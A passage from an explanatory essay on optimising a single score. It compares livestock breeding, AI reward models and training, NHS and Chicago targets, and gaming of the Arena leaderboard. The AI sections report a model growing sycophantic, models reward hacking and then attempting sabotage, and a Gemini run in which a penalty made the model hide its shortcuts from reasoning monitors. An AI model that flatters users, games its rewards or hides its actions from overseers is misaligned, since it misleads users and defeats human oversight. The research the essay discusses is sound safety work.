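| Broilers: 1991 commercial strain and 1957 stock | Deaths by 42 days of age | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| The same broilers | A defect of the leg bone | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| Chickens bred for high and for low weight | Defective eggs | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Turkeys bred for weight and unselected turkeys | Deaths in an outbreak of the disease erysipelas | 11.8% | 1.6% |
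| Boars bred for lean growth and unselected boars | Weak rear legs | 41.5% | 28.1% |
| Cows bred for milk yield and unselected cows | Days from calving to next pregnancy | 217 | 74 |

Some of these comparisons are weaker than others. The two groups of broilers came from different original populations, and the cow experiment had only ten animals in each group. A larger experiment, with 625 Holsteins, found no difference between selected and unselected cows in how the time to the next pregnancy changed over the years. The evidence on disease in cattle is also mixed, since higher milk yield tended to go with more udder infections and leg problems but fewer ovarian cysts.

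Rauw and colleagues found the clearest damage in chickens, whose breeders had selected almost entirely for body weight. Pig and cattle breeders had selected for more traits, and the results in those animals were less consistent. The optimisation claim predicts this pattern, although chicken breeders had also selected more intensely and over more generations.

The history of dairy cows also suggests that harm from selection can appear late. In data from before 1970, researchers saw little or no association between milk yield and poor fertility. They reported this association more often after 1975, as yields rose. A breeder who checked for a trade-off in the 1960s could reasonably have concluded that there was none.

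### Why the other traits change

A single gene can affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Genes for different traits can also lie close together on a chromosome, so that animals tend to inherit them together. Either can produce a genetic correlation, and selection on one trait then changes the other. Rauw and colleagues give the standard formula for the change in the second trait in one generation:

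change = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

Here i is the strength of selection on the first trait, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r is the genetic correlation, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the second trait. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences.

Suppose milk yield has a heritability of 0.36 and fertility 0.09, with a genetic correlation of −0.5. If the parents' milk yield averages one standard deviation above the herd's, the next generation's yield rises by 0.36 standard deviations and its fertility falls by √0.36 × √0.09 × 0.5 = 0.09. The herd's records may not show this trade-off, because well-fed cows both give more milk and conceive more easily, which can cancel out the negative genetic correlation.

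Competition for resources explains why so many of these correlations are negative. Energy that goes into milk cannot also go into fighting an infection. In early lactation, high-yielding cows generally use more energy than they eat and draw on their body reserves. Cows giving over 12,000 kilograms of milk lost almost twice as much body condition as cows giving under 6,000. Competition works partly through pleiotropy, since a gene that moves energy from one use to another affects both. The theorems about an employee with limited effort depend on the same kind of trade-off.

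When animals have more resources, both traits can improve. Farm animals don't have to search for food or escape predators, which frees energy for production, and better feed supplies more. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield on the welfare* explains that this helps until resources become limiting again. Rauw and colleagues expect traits outside the breeding goal to suffer first, including the reserves an animal needs to cope with unexpected stress.

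Some side effects come from excess rather than scarcity. In *Side effects of selection in laboratory animals*, Roberts suggests that breeding mice for fast early growth favours a large appetite, which does not shrink enough when lean growth slows, so the older animals get fat. Something similar seems to have happened in chickens. Experimenters could force-feed newly hatched chicks from a low-weight line 150% more food than they chose to eat, but could not overfeed chicks from the high-weight line, apparently because those chicks already ate as much as their guts could hold.

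### The breeders' reply

Breeders can avoid much of this damage without giving up a single score. A *selection index* adds up several traits, each with its own weight:

I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The x terms are an animal's measured traits and the b terms are the weights. The goal is the animal's total genetic merit, H = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ, where each g is the genetic value of a trait, which nobody can observe directly, and each a is what one unit of that trait is worth. The weights that make the index follow H as closely as possible are

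b = P⁻¹Ga

P contains the variances and covariances of the measured traits, and G contains those of their genetic values. According to *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes* (Hazel, 1943), a breeder must know each trait's relative economic value, heritability and standard deviation, and the observed and genetic correlations between traits, to calculate the weights.

In the dairy example, suppose that milk yield and fertility show no overall correlation in the herd and that a standard deviation of fertility is worth three times as much as one of milk. The best weights are then 0.09 for milk and 0.18 for fertility. With the same strength of selection, milk improves by 0.08 standard deviations per generation and fertility by 0.04, but milk yield rises less than a quarter as fast as before. If the two traits are worth the same, the formula gives fertility a weight of zero, and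 fertility falls just as it did under selection for milk alone. Including a trait in the goal therefore protects it only if the breeder values it enough.

Breeders have widened their goals. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural knowledge platform, describes dairy fertility as an example of corrective breeding. The decline in fertility became apparent around 2000, and breeders have since given more weight to health and reproduction. From about 2010 they could also estimate an animal's genetic merit from its DNA, which helps with traits such as fertility that are hard to improve using an animal's own records. Fertility in several Holstein populations has since begun to recover, though better herd management has also contributed.

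Commercial breeding of laying hens has moved the same way. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* calculates that selecting on many traits at once improves egg weight, shell strength, feathering and later laying performance in group cages, while early laying performance stays about level. Breeding companies also test related hens on different farms, and WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* reports that survival responds to this selection more than egg production does.

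A selection index is still a single number that breeders try to increase, but it is safer than selecting for one trait because it includes more of what matters and accounts for how the traits affect each other. It offers no protection to traits that nobody records. Estimates of genetic correlations are also seldom precise and can differ between populations, so breeders have to keep measuring and revising the weights.

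### Comparing animals with designed systems

An animal is a poor model of an engineered system in several ways. Its organs share a limited supply of energy, and natural selection has already balanced their competing demands, so strong selection for one trait is likely to disrupt another. A new machine may have plenty of spare capacity. Engineers can also add resources or separate two functions that interfere with each other, whereas a breeder must work mostly with the genes already in the herd. Mistakes are harder to undo in animals. Rauw and colleagues estimate that a change of breeding programme takes five to ten years to alter the genetic trend in commercial livestock, while a software company can go back to an earlier version if it has kept a copy.

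The comparison is more useful when a designed system also has parts that share limited capacity and an optimiser that uses only the final score. Developers train an AI model by adjusting many shared internal numbers, so a change that improves one ability can alter another. The breeding experiments give developers a reason to test abilities they are not trying to improve, and to keep testing as optimisation pressure increases. Developers cannot use the experiments to predict which abilities will get worse, or whether any will.

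## Experiments that trained AI models on one score

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then usually to imitate a set of good answers. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each answer a score called a *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Repeating this over many thousands of prompts steadily pushes the model towards higher scores on a single measure, much as a breeder raises milk yield by mating only the cows that give the most milk. Unlike breeders, AI researchers can make exact copies of a model, train each copy on a different score and compare the results.

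For a maths problem or a piece of code, a program can often check the answer exactly. Nobody has an exact checker for advice or essays, so developers train a second AI model, the *reward model*, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. An answer that is one point ahead should therefore win about 73% of the time. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and it learns from a limited number of comparisons.

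### Answers that score higher and get worse

In their 2022 paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a chatbot is optimised hard against such a proxy. Human judges are expensive, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (internal numbers) and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxies on those labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a chatbot against one proxy at a time while tracking the gold score.

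They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by picking the best of n answers. Under both, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. These curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original, α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks when the program picks the best of about 1,400 answers, and picking the best of about 200 billion is no better than taking one at random. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and confirmed that it predicted the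 results up to 60,000.

The gold score fell less steeply when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger chatbot did not exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one, which the researchers had not expected. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart, because the optimised chatbot wrote answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised chatbot still scores well on new prompts, but the score measures the wrong thing.

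The experiment's main weakness is the gold model. It is an imperfect proxy for people, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between what the labels record and what people want. The gold model is also closely related to the proxy models it scored, and may share their errors.

### Later work on reward models

The rise and fall is common but not inevitable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation across several methods, including training directly on preferences without a separate reward model, but its conclusion that a flawed score will eventually make quality drop is too strong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Depending on which answers a proxy overrates,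 true quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

More feedback postpones the fall, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in gold reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that relationship were exact, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%. The researchers selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a chatbot, and they too used no human judges.

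Developers can also collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with small models. In the first round, the gold score eventually dropped below its starting level. By the fourth, it stayed positive even under strong optimisation. The best results came when the reward model learned from all the earlier comparisons and the chatbot restarted each round from its original version. Improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Chatbots that continued from the previous round's version did much worse. Their answers had become so uniform that they left little variety for further training to use, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. So revising the target late may not undo the damage unless the developer has kept an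 earlier copy of the chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

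An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer gets the higher reward as long as user feedback has less than a third of the total weight. Above a third, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, and training makes flattery more common. The problem in this example is the weight given to user feedback. The feedback itself still has value, and OpenAI still describes a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something went wrong.

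OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but none of the formal release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the positive results and released it. By Sunday 27 April, early use had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

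In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission is unusually frank, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

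### Overconfidence, and a score that corrects it

Exact checkers avoid many of these problems, but they measure only correctness. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that learned rewards still suffer from over-optimisation, which is partly why the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided them when it trained its reasoning model R1. A *reasoning model* writes out its working before it answers, and developers usually train it on problems whose answers a program can check.

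A drop in some other quality could then have two explanations. The model may be unable to improve at one thing without getting worse at the other, in which case a better score can only change the balance between them. Or the other quality may have dropped because nothing rewarded it. Researchers can test which explanation is right by adding that quality to the score and training again.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ran this test for *calibration*, the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one treats a lucky guess like knowledge and an honest "I don't know" like a mistake. Damani and colleagues subtracted a penalty for misplaced confidence:

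reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. Consider an answer with a 30% chance of being correct. If the model claims certainty, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of −0.4. If it states a confidence of 0.3, it earns 0.09 on average, the most it can get with that answer. In general, an answer with probability p of being correct earns at most p² on average. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

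With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, the same answer would earn about −0.31 at best. A wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would have a reason to be wrong on purpose.

The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They then tested the copies on similar questions and on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and maths. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

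| Training | Accuracy, trained type | Calibration error, trained type | Accuracy, other types | Calibration error, other types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone was right 63% of the time on the trained type and had a calibration error of 0.37. These two figures sum to 1, as they do for the other types and as they would for a model that claimed complete certainty about every answer. Its calibration on the trained type improved only because it was right more often. Adding calibration to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on that type and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the overconfidence therefore arose because the reward left out calibration, and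 a better score could fix it.

Other experiments also found damage to calibration, but their results differ on whether repairing it reduces accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model on maths raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made it more overconfident. Existing methods of correcting the overconfidence reduced accuracy. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) suggests that the correction method causes this loss. It measures the model's confidence from the probabilities of two reserved symbols and trains this measure separately from the ordinary reward for correctness. With this method, both accuracy and calibration improved in maths and programming.

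According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, after this kind of training models also often stop declining questions they should decline and give assertive answers instead. Anyone who looks only at the number of correct answers could mistake this for pure progress.

### Reasoning and following instructions

The case for a real trade-off is stronger for following instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, gave 23 open reasoning models 420 maths problems with added instructions, such as to use no commas or to finish with a particular phrase. A program checked whether the models complied. The best model followed all its instructions in only 50.71% of cases. Most models also solved fewer problems with the added instructions, and one small model dropped from 53% to 32%.

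On two general tests of instruction-following, the reasoning versions of several models did worse than the ordinary chat versions built from the same starting point. This comparison is only suggestive, because the versions may differ in more than their reasoning training. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Fu and colleagues forced models to keep their reasoning short. The models then followed instructions better but solved fewer problems. Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer.

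Among the 23 models, those that solved more problems also tended to follow more instructions, with a correlation of about 0.77. But comparing different models cannot show whether training one ability improves the other. Such correlations can even change sign depending on which models are compared, as Sha and Zhao (2026) found in *BenchScope* for two other tests.

Some of the damage happens while a model is answering, regardless of what training changed. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that asking for explicit reasoning could make them worse at following simple instructions, such as writing at least 400 words. One of its proposed remedies is to let a model reason only when reasoning is likely to help, which a developer can do without giving up any ability the model has learned.

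Further training can also help. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) used a reasoning model's own internal signals to reward it for following instructions, and reports a significant improvement with no loss of reasoning performance. The starting models could therefore still improve at one ability without getting worse at the other. Developers have to choose between the two abilities only when neither can improve without some loss of the other, and a model trained on one score may be well short of that point. We don't know how much conflict would remain there, and results from the small open models of 2025 are weak evidence about it.

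### Gains and losses outside the trained tasks

Developers cannot train a model on everything its users will ask, so they rely on training to carry over from one kind of task to another. In the calibration experiment, for example, the model learned to state its confidence on one type of question, and its calibration error on six other sets of questions fell from 0.40 to 0.21. Its accuracy on them rose by about three percentage points, whereas training for correctness alone raised it by less than one. In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the model on maths, and again its accuracy on other subjects rose slightly.

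Damani and colleagues suggest that calibration may carry over because the model uses the same internal numbers to solve a problem and to judge its solution. Sharing these numbers can therefore help abilities improve together as well as cause them to interfere with each other, so training has no general tendency to improve one ability by weakening another. But the gains are not automatic. When Damani and colleagues first had the model imitate 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty, and then trained it on maths, its calibration was excellent but its accuracy on other subjects dropped considerably.

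The combination of training methods may also matter. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compares reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on trivia questions. Calibration was worse in models trained only by imitation or only by reinforcement, and better in those trained by both. These were finished models from different developers, so other differences could explain the result.

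Bad behaviour learned in one task can also carry over to others. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, a model that learned to do this in real coding exercises went on to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, though the training had rewarded neither. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce this with openly available models and tools. The models consistently learned to cheat, and some then behaved very badly in some tests for other misconduct, but the effect was not consistent across tests. Whether cheating leads to other misconduct seems to depend on details of the model and its training that researchers do not yet understand.

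Better measurement may help with this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. AI developers have had mostly qualitative arguments about how selection on one trait changes another, an effect for which breeders have long had a formula.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

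A training run at Google shows how penalising reward hacking can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a more detailed passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would have been 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones would have risen about fourfold, from 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

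Google analysed only one small run, which was not part of any product. But in a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

In the open reproduction of Anthropic's experiment, even a penalty not aimed at the reasoning had a similar effect. When the researchers penalised the models for moving away from their original behaviour, the models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

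Adding a term to the score therefore does not guarantee a better score. The calibration reward worked because it compared what the model wrote with whether its answer was correct, so the model could not raise its reward by changing its wording alone. Google's penalty depended only on the wording, so the model could avoid it by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning.

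## Schools, hospitals and AI leaderboards judged by one number

When a government sets a target for a public service, the targeted number usually improves. Researchers have to work out why from records that other people kept, because they cannot copy a country's hospitals and give each copy a different target, as they can with an AI model.

An ambulance service may have a target of reaching 75% of emergencies within eight minutes. If the reported share rises, ambulances may be arriving sooner, which is a *real gain*. Staff may be recording nine-minute journeys as eight, which is a *false gain*. Managers may also have moved ambulances from the countryside into town, so that a rural patient who used to wait 12 minutes now waits 25. This *loss elsewhere* doesn't affect the reported share, because both journeys miss the target. All three can happen at once. To tell them apart, researchers need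 information from a source that the people under pressure to meet the target do not control.

### Waiting times in the English health service

From 2001, the Department of Health published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each English *trust*, a body that runs hospitals or ambulances in the National Health Service (NHS). The rating drew on about 50 kinds of targets, including a few key ones such as waiting times. Managers of trusts with poor ratings faced public shaming and a higher risk of dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet production planning.

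The reported improvements were large. The share of patients spending more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the departments. The eight-minute ambulance target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts met it for only 40% of life-threatening calls. After it became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. The target had not changed, so the new consequences for managers probably explain much of the jump in the figures.

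Patients' reports suggest that part of the improvement was real. In a survey for 2002–03, 69% of emergency patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department, and two years later 77% said so. But the official figure for the later year was 96%. Some patients may have misremembered, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the 19-percentage-point gap.

Inspectors caught the ambulance services by looking at the distribution of their recorded response times. If a service records its times honestly, the number of calls at each time should decline fairly smoothly after the peak, with some random variation. Some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and a shortage of calls just after it, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes. The inspectors found evidence of these "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts. Trusts also differed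 in when they started the clock and which calls they counted as life-threatening. The share of calls counted as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured. One target required hospitals to give emergency patients a bed within 12 hours of admission, and a hospital could meet it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Auditors also found that nine trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. At five of the trusts, the changes emerged only after pressure from outsiders.

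The eye department of a major hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to the hospital's own incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and this is probably an underestimate. Researchers also found no relationship between the star ratings and the quality of adult critical care.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Trusts supplied much of the data for their own ratings, and no one audited it systematically. Evidence of gaming came mostly from separate inquiries, which found it in 7% to 33% of the organisations they examined.

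### Test scores in Chicago

In the 1996–97 school year, Chicago began holding schools accountable for their pupils' scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which covered reading and maths. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* reports that the city put 71 elementary schools on probation that year and that their staff were extremely worried about losing their jobs. Pupils' scores rose substantially in the following years.

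Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives And Behavior*, found that scores on the Iowa test improved sharply after the policy began, relative to both Chicago's earlier trend and results in other large Midwestern cities. But the policy did not raise younger pupils' scores on a second, state-run exam that carried little consequence for schools. An analysis of individual questions suggested that the Iowa gains came from skills specific to that test and from pupils trying harder.

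Younger pupils may still have learned something extra, since the two exams may cover different material and pupils who know that an exam doesn't matter may not show everything they have learned. But a broad improvement in reading and maths should have appeared on both exams, so a large part of the gain on the Iowa test probably didn't reflect learning. A pupil who tries harder gets a more accurate score than one who gives up halfway, but when pupils try harder than they did the year before, the rise in scores overstates what the school taught.

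Jacob also found that teachers shifted their attention away from science and social studies, which were outside the target. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this when effort on one task displaces effort on another. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and held more back a year.

How a district turns scores into a target can also decide which pupils benefit. Suppose a school gets credit for each pupil who scores at least 60, and a teacher has time to raise one pupil's score by five points. The school gains credit if the teacher helps a pupil who has 58, but not if the teacher helps one who has 30 or 80. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, found this pattern among Chicago's fifth-graders. Reading and maths scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range, but the lowest-achieving pupils made no gains, which a higher average could hide.

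### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. The leaderboard opened in 2023 and became the standard way to compare chatbots, partly because multiple-choice tests reflected little of how people used them.

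Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome as well as useful access to data. They found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores and publish only the best. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and on that basis attributed to Meta 27 versions entered in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. They acknowledge that this method is approximate.

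Choosing the best of several scores produces a false gain even if the versions tested are identical. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was only statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher score benefits from the noise. The intervals extend roughly 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points above their true level. More votes would shrink this margin.

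The two sides disagree widely about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulation in which privately testing ten versions adds about 100 points, though elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for twenty. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers let the versions vary, and calculated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The figures partly measure different things. The simulated versions differ in how much people really like them, so much of their boost comes from picking a version people like more. Arena's 11 points are the part due to luck, which disappears as new votes come in. A company with many private entries can get both kinds of gain, while a rival that enters one model gets neither.

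Meta's published score was also a poor guide to the Llama 4 model that people could download, because the model on the leaderboard was a different version. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data from the contests and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. The data are useful because people repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

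To estimate how useful the data are, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena conversations in the training data. They tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. For the Arena prompts, an AI judge compared the copies' answers with those of a model from Meta.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
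| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. The MMLU score fell only slightly, and the copy with the most Arena data did better than the one with 30%, so this is weak evidence that other abilities suffered. Arena pointed out that a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge do not reproduce its live contests between models. According to The Decoder, its operators also defended such optimisation, saying that if testing and data help developers satisfy the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This is a fair point for users who resemble Arena's voters. But one sample of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer, and people can prefer an answer that flatters them, as OpenAI learned from its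 GPT-4o update.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. It promised in its 2025 reply to mark a score as provisional if a company had tested more than ten versions at once. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the score of any privately tested model preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena also publishes each model's plausible range of ranks, which makes small lucky leads easier to recognise, and keeps a public list of retired models.

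These rules mainly reduce false gains. Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private testing, perhaps to three versions at a time, but Arena has not done this. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version of the policy that also covers AI agents, still lets companies test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. However, the site now depends less on one ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 lists separate leaderboards for text, code, images and agents, and Arena added one for 3D work in November.

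### The case for a crude target

Long waits had been a chronic problem in the NHS for 40 years before the star ratings. In March 2003, after two years of ratings, virtually no patient in England was recorded as having waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. The share of patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, where governments did not publish star ratings or punish managers in the same way. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, has "no doubt" that the policy of targets and terror worked in England, because it made managers concentrate on waiting times.

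Removing a target does not protect what it fails to measure. In the 1990s, before hospitals had star ratings, many children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The hospital did not hide its high death rate, and the official inquiry did not blame bad or uncaring people. Star ratings would not have caught the problem.

Bevan and Hood therefore do not recommend abolishing targets. Governments have often tried the alternatives, including grants for particular activities and direct orders from the centre, and these cause problems too. A crude target is easiest to defend when what it measures is in a very bad state, as English waiting times were, because there is a lot of room for real improvement. The case is weaker for a chatbot already near the top of a leaderboard, where a few points of luck can change its rank.

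### Designing a metric that is harder to game

Manheim suggests that designers begin by imagining how they would cheat. Designers who tried this with the eye department's target would soon have noticed that follow-up appointments did not count. They could then have added a measure of those appointments, an approach Manheim calls diversification. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, no other subject counts, so adding even a rough measure of time spent on art gives the school a reason to keep teaching it.

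Adding measures helps only if people cannot cheat on all of them in the same way. The star ratings already used about 50 kinds of targets, and people could have cheated on many of them by altering records. Bevan and Hood want independent auditors to check the data, and inspectors to visit hospitals at random and talk to staff. Staff at Bristol were distressed by what was happening in the heart unit, so an inspector who talked to them might have learned of problems that the statistics didn't show.

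Designers can also keep part of the metric uncertain. Exam boards, for example, keep the questions secret. Bevan and Hood point out that drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. A designer can also choose the weights at random, or drop a measure afterwards if people have gamed it. Manheim warns that secrets leak with repeated use, and that people may find random or late decisions unfair. Choosing the metric afterwards also lets officials favour their friends.

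Another proposal is to reward people for reaching a fixed standard but not for exceeding it. This removes the incentive to maximise a number, but the ambulance and Chicago targets were fixed standards, and both encouraged people to concentrate on cases near the threshold. Even a limit can become a target, as when regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work and airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

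Human judgement can cover qualities that are hard to count, although it invites flattery and takes time. Manheim's most modest suggestion, which may be the most useful, is to keep measuring but use the results as feedback instead of attaching rewards to them. A school could use test scores to find teachers who need help and colleagues who could mentor them. This reduces the pressure to cheat, but it also weakens the incentive that seems to have shortened English waiting times. Manheim recommends using no metric where one would do more harm than good.

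### What would have happened without the target

To measure a target's effect, researchers need to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the target, which nobody can observe. The four British health services provide a rare substitute. REF's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* describes them as very similar apart from their models of governance. But the waiting-list comparison relies on reported figures, and English managers had the strongest reasons to falsify theirs. The comparison also covers only the waits that were targeted. Without matching figures for cancelled follow-up appointments in Scotland and Wales, nobody can tell how many of England's cancellations would have happened without the target.

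Jacob's comparison with other cities removes the effect of trends they shared with Chicago, but not the effect of changes in Chicago alone. Education Next mentions that immigration may have lowered the city's scores in those years, while returning middle-class families would have raised them. Chatbot Arena has no comparison group, because every major developer knew about the leaderboard. Without the leaderboard, companies might have built better chatbots or optimised for the older multiple-choice tests.

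Inquiries also find some effects more easily than others. Staff had filled in a form for each of the 25 patients who lost their sight, so the hospital could count them. Nobody fills in a form for a patient whose sight was saved by an earlier first appointment, so a list of known cases can make a target look worse than it was. The list can also make the target look better than it was, because undiscovered gaming still counts as improvement in the official figures.

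## Test scores in people and the general factor of intelligence

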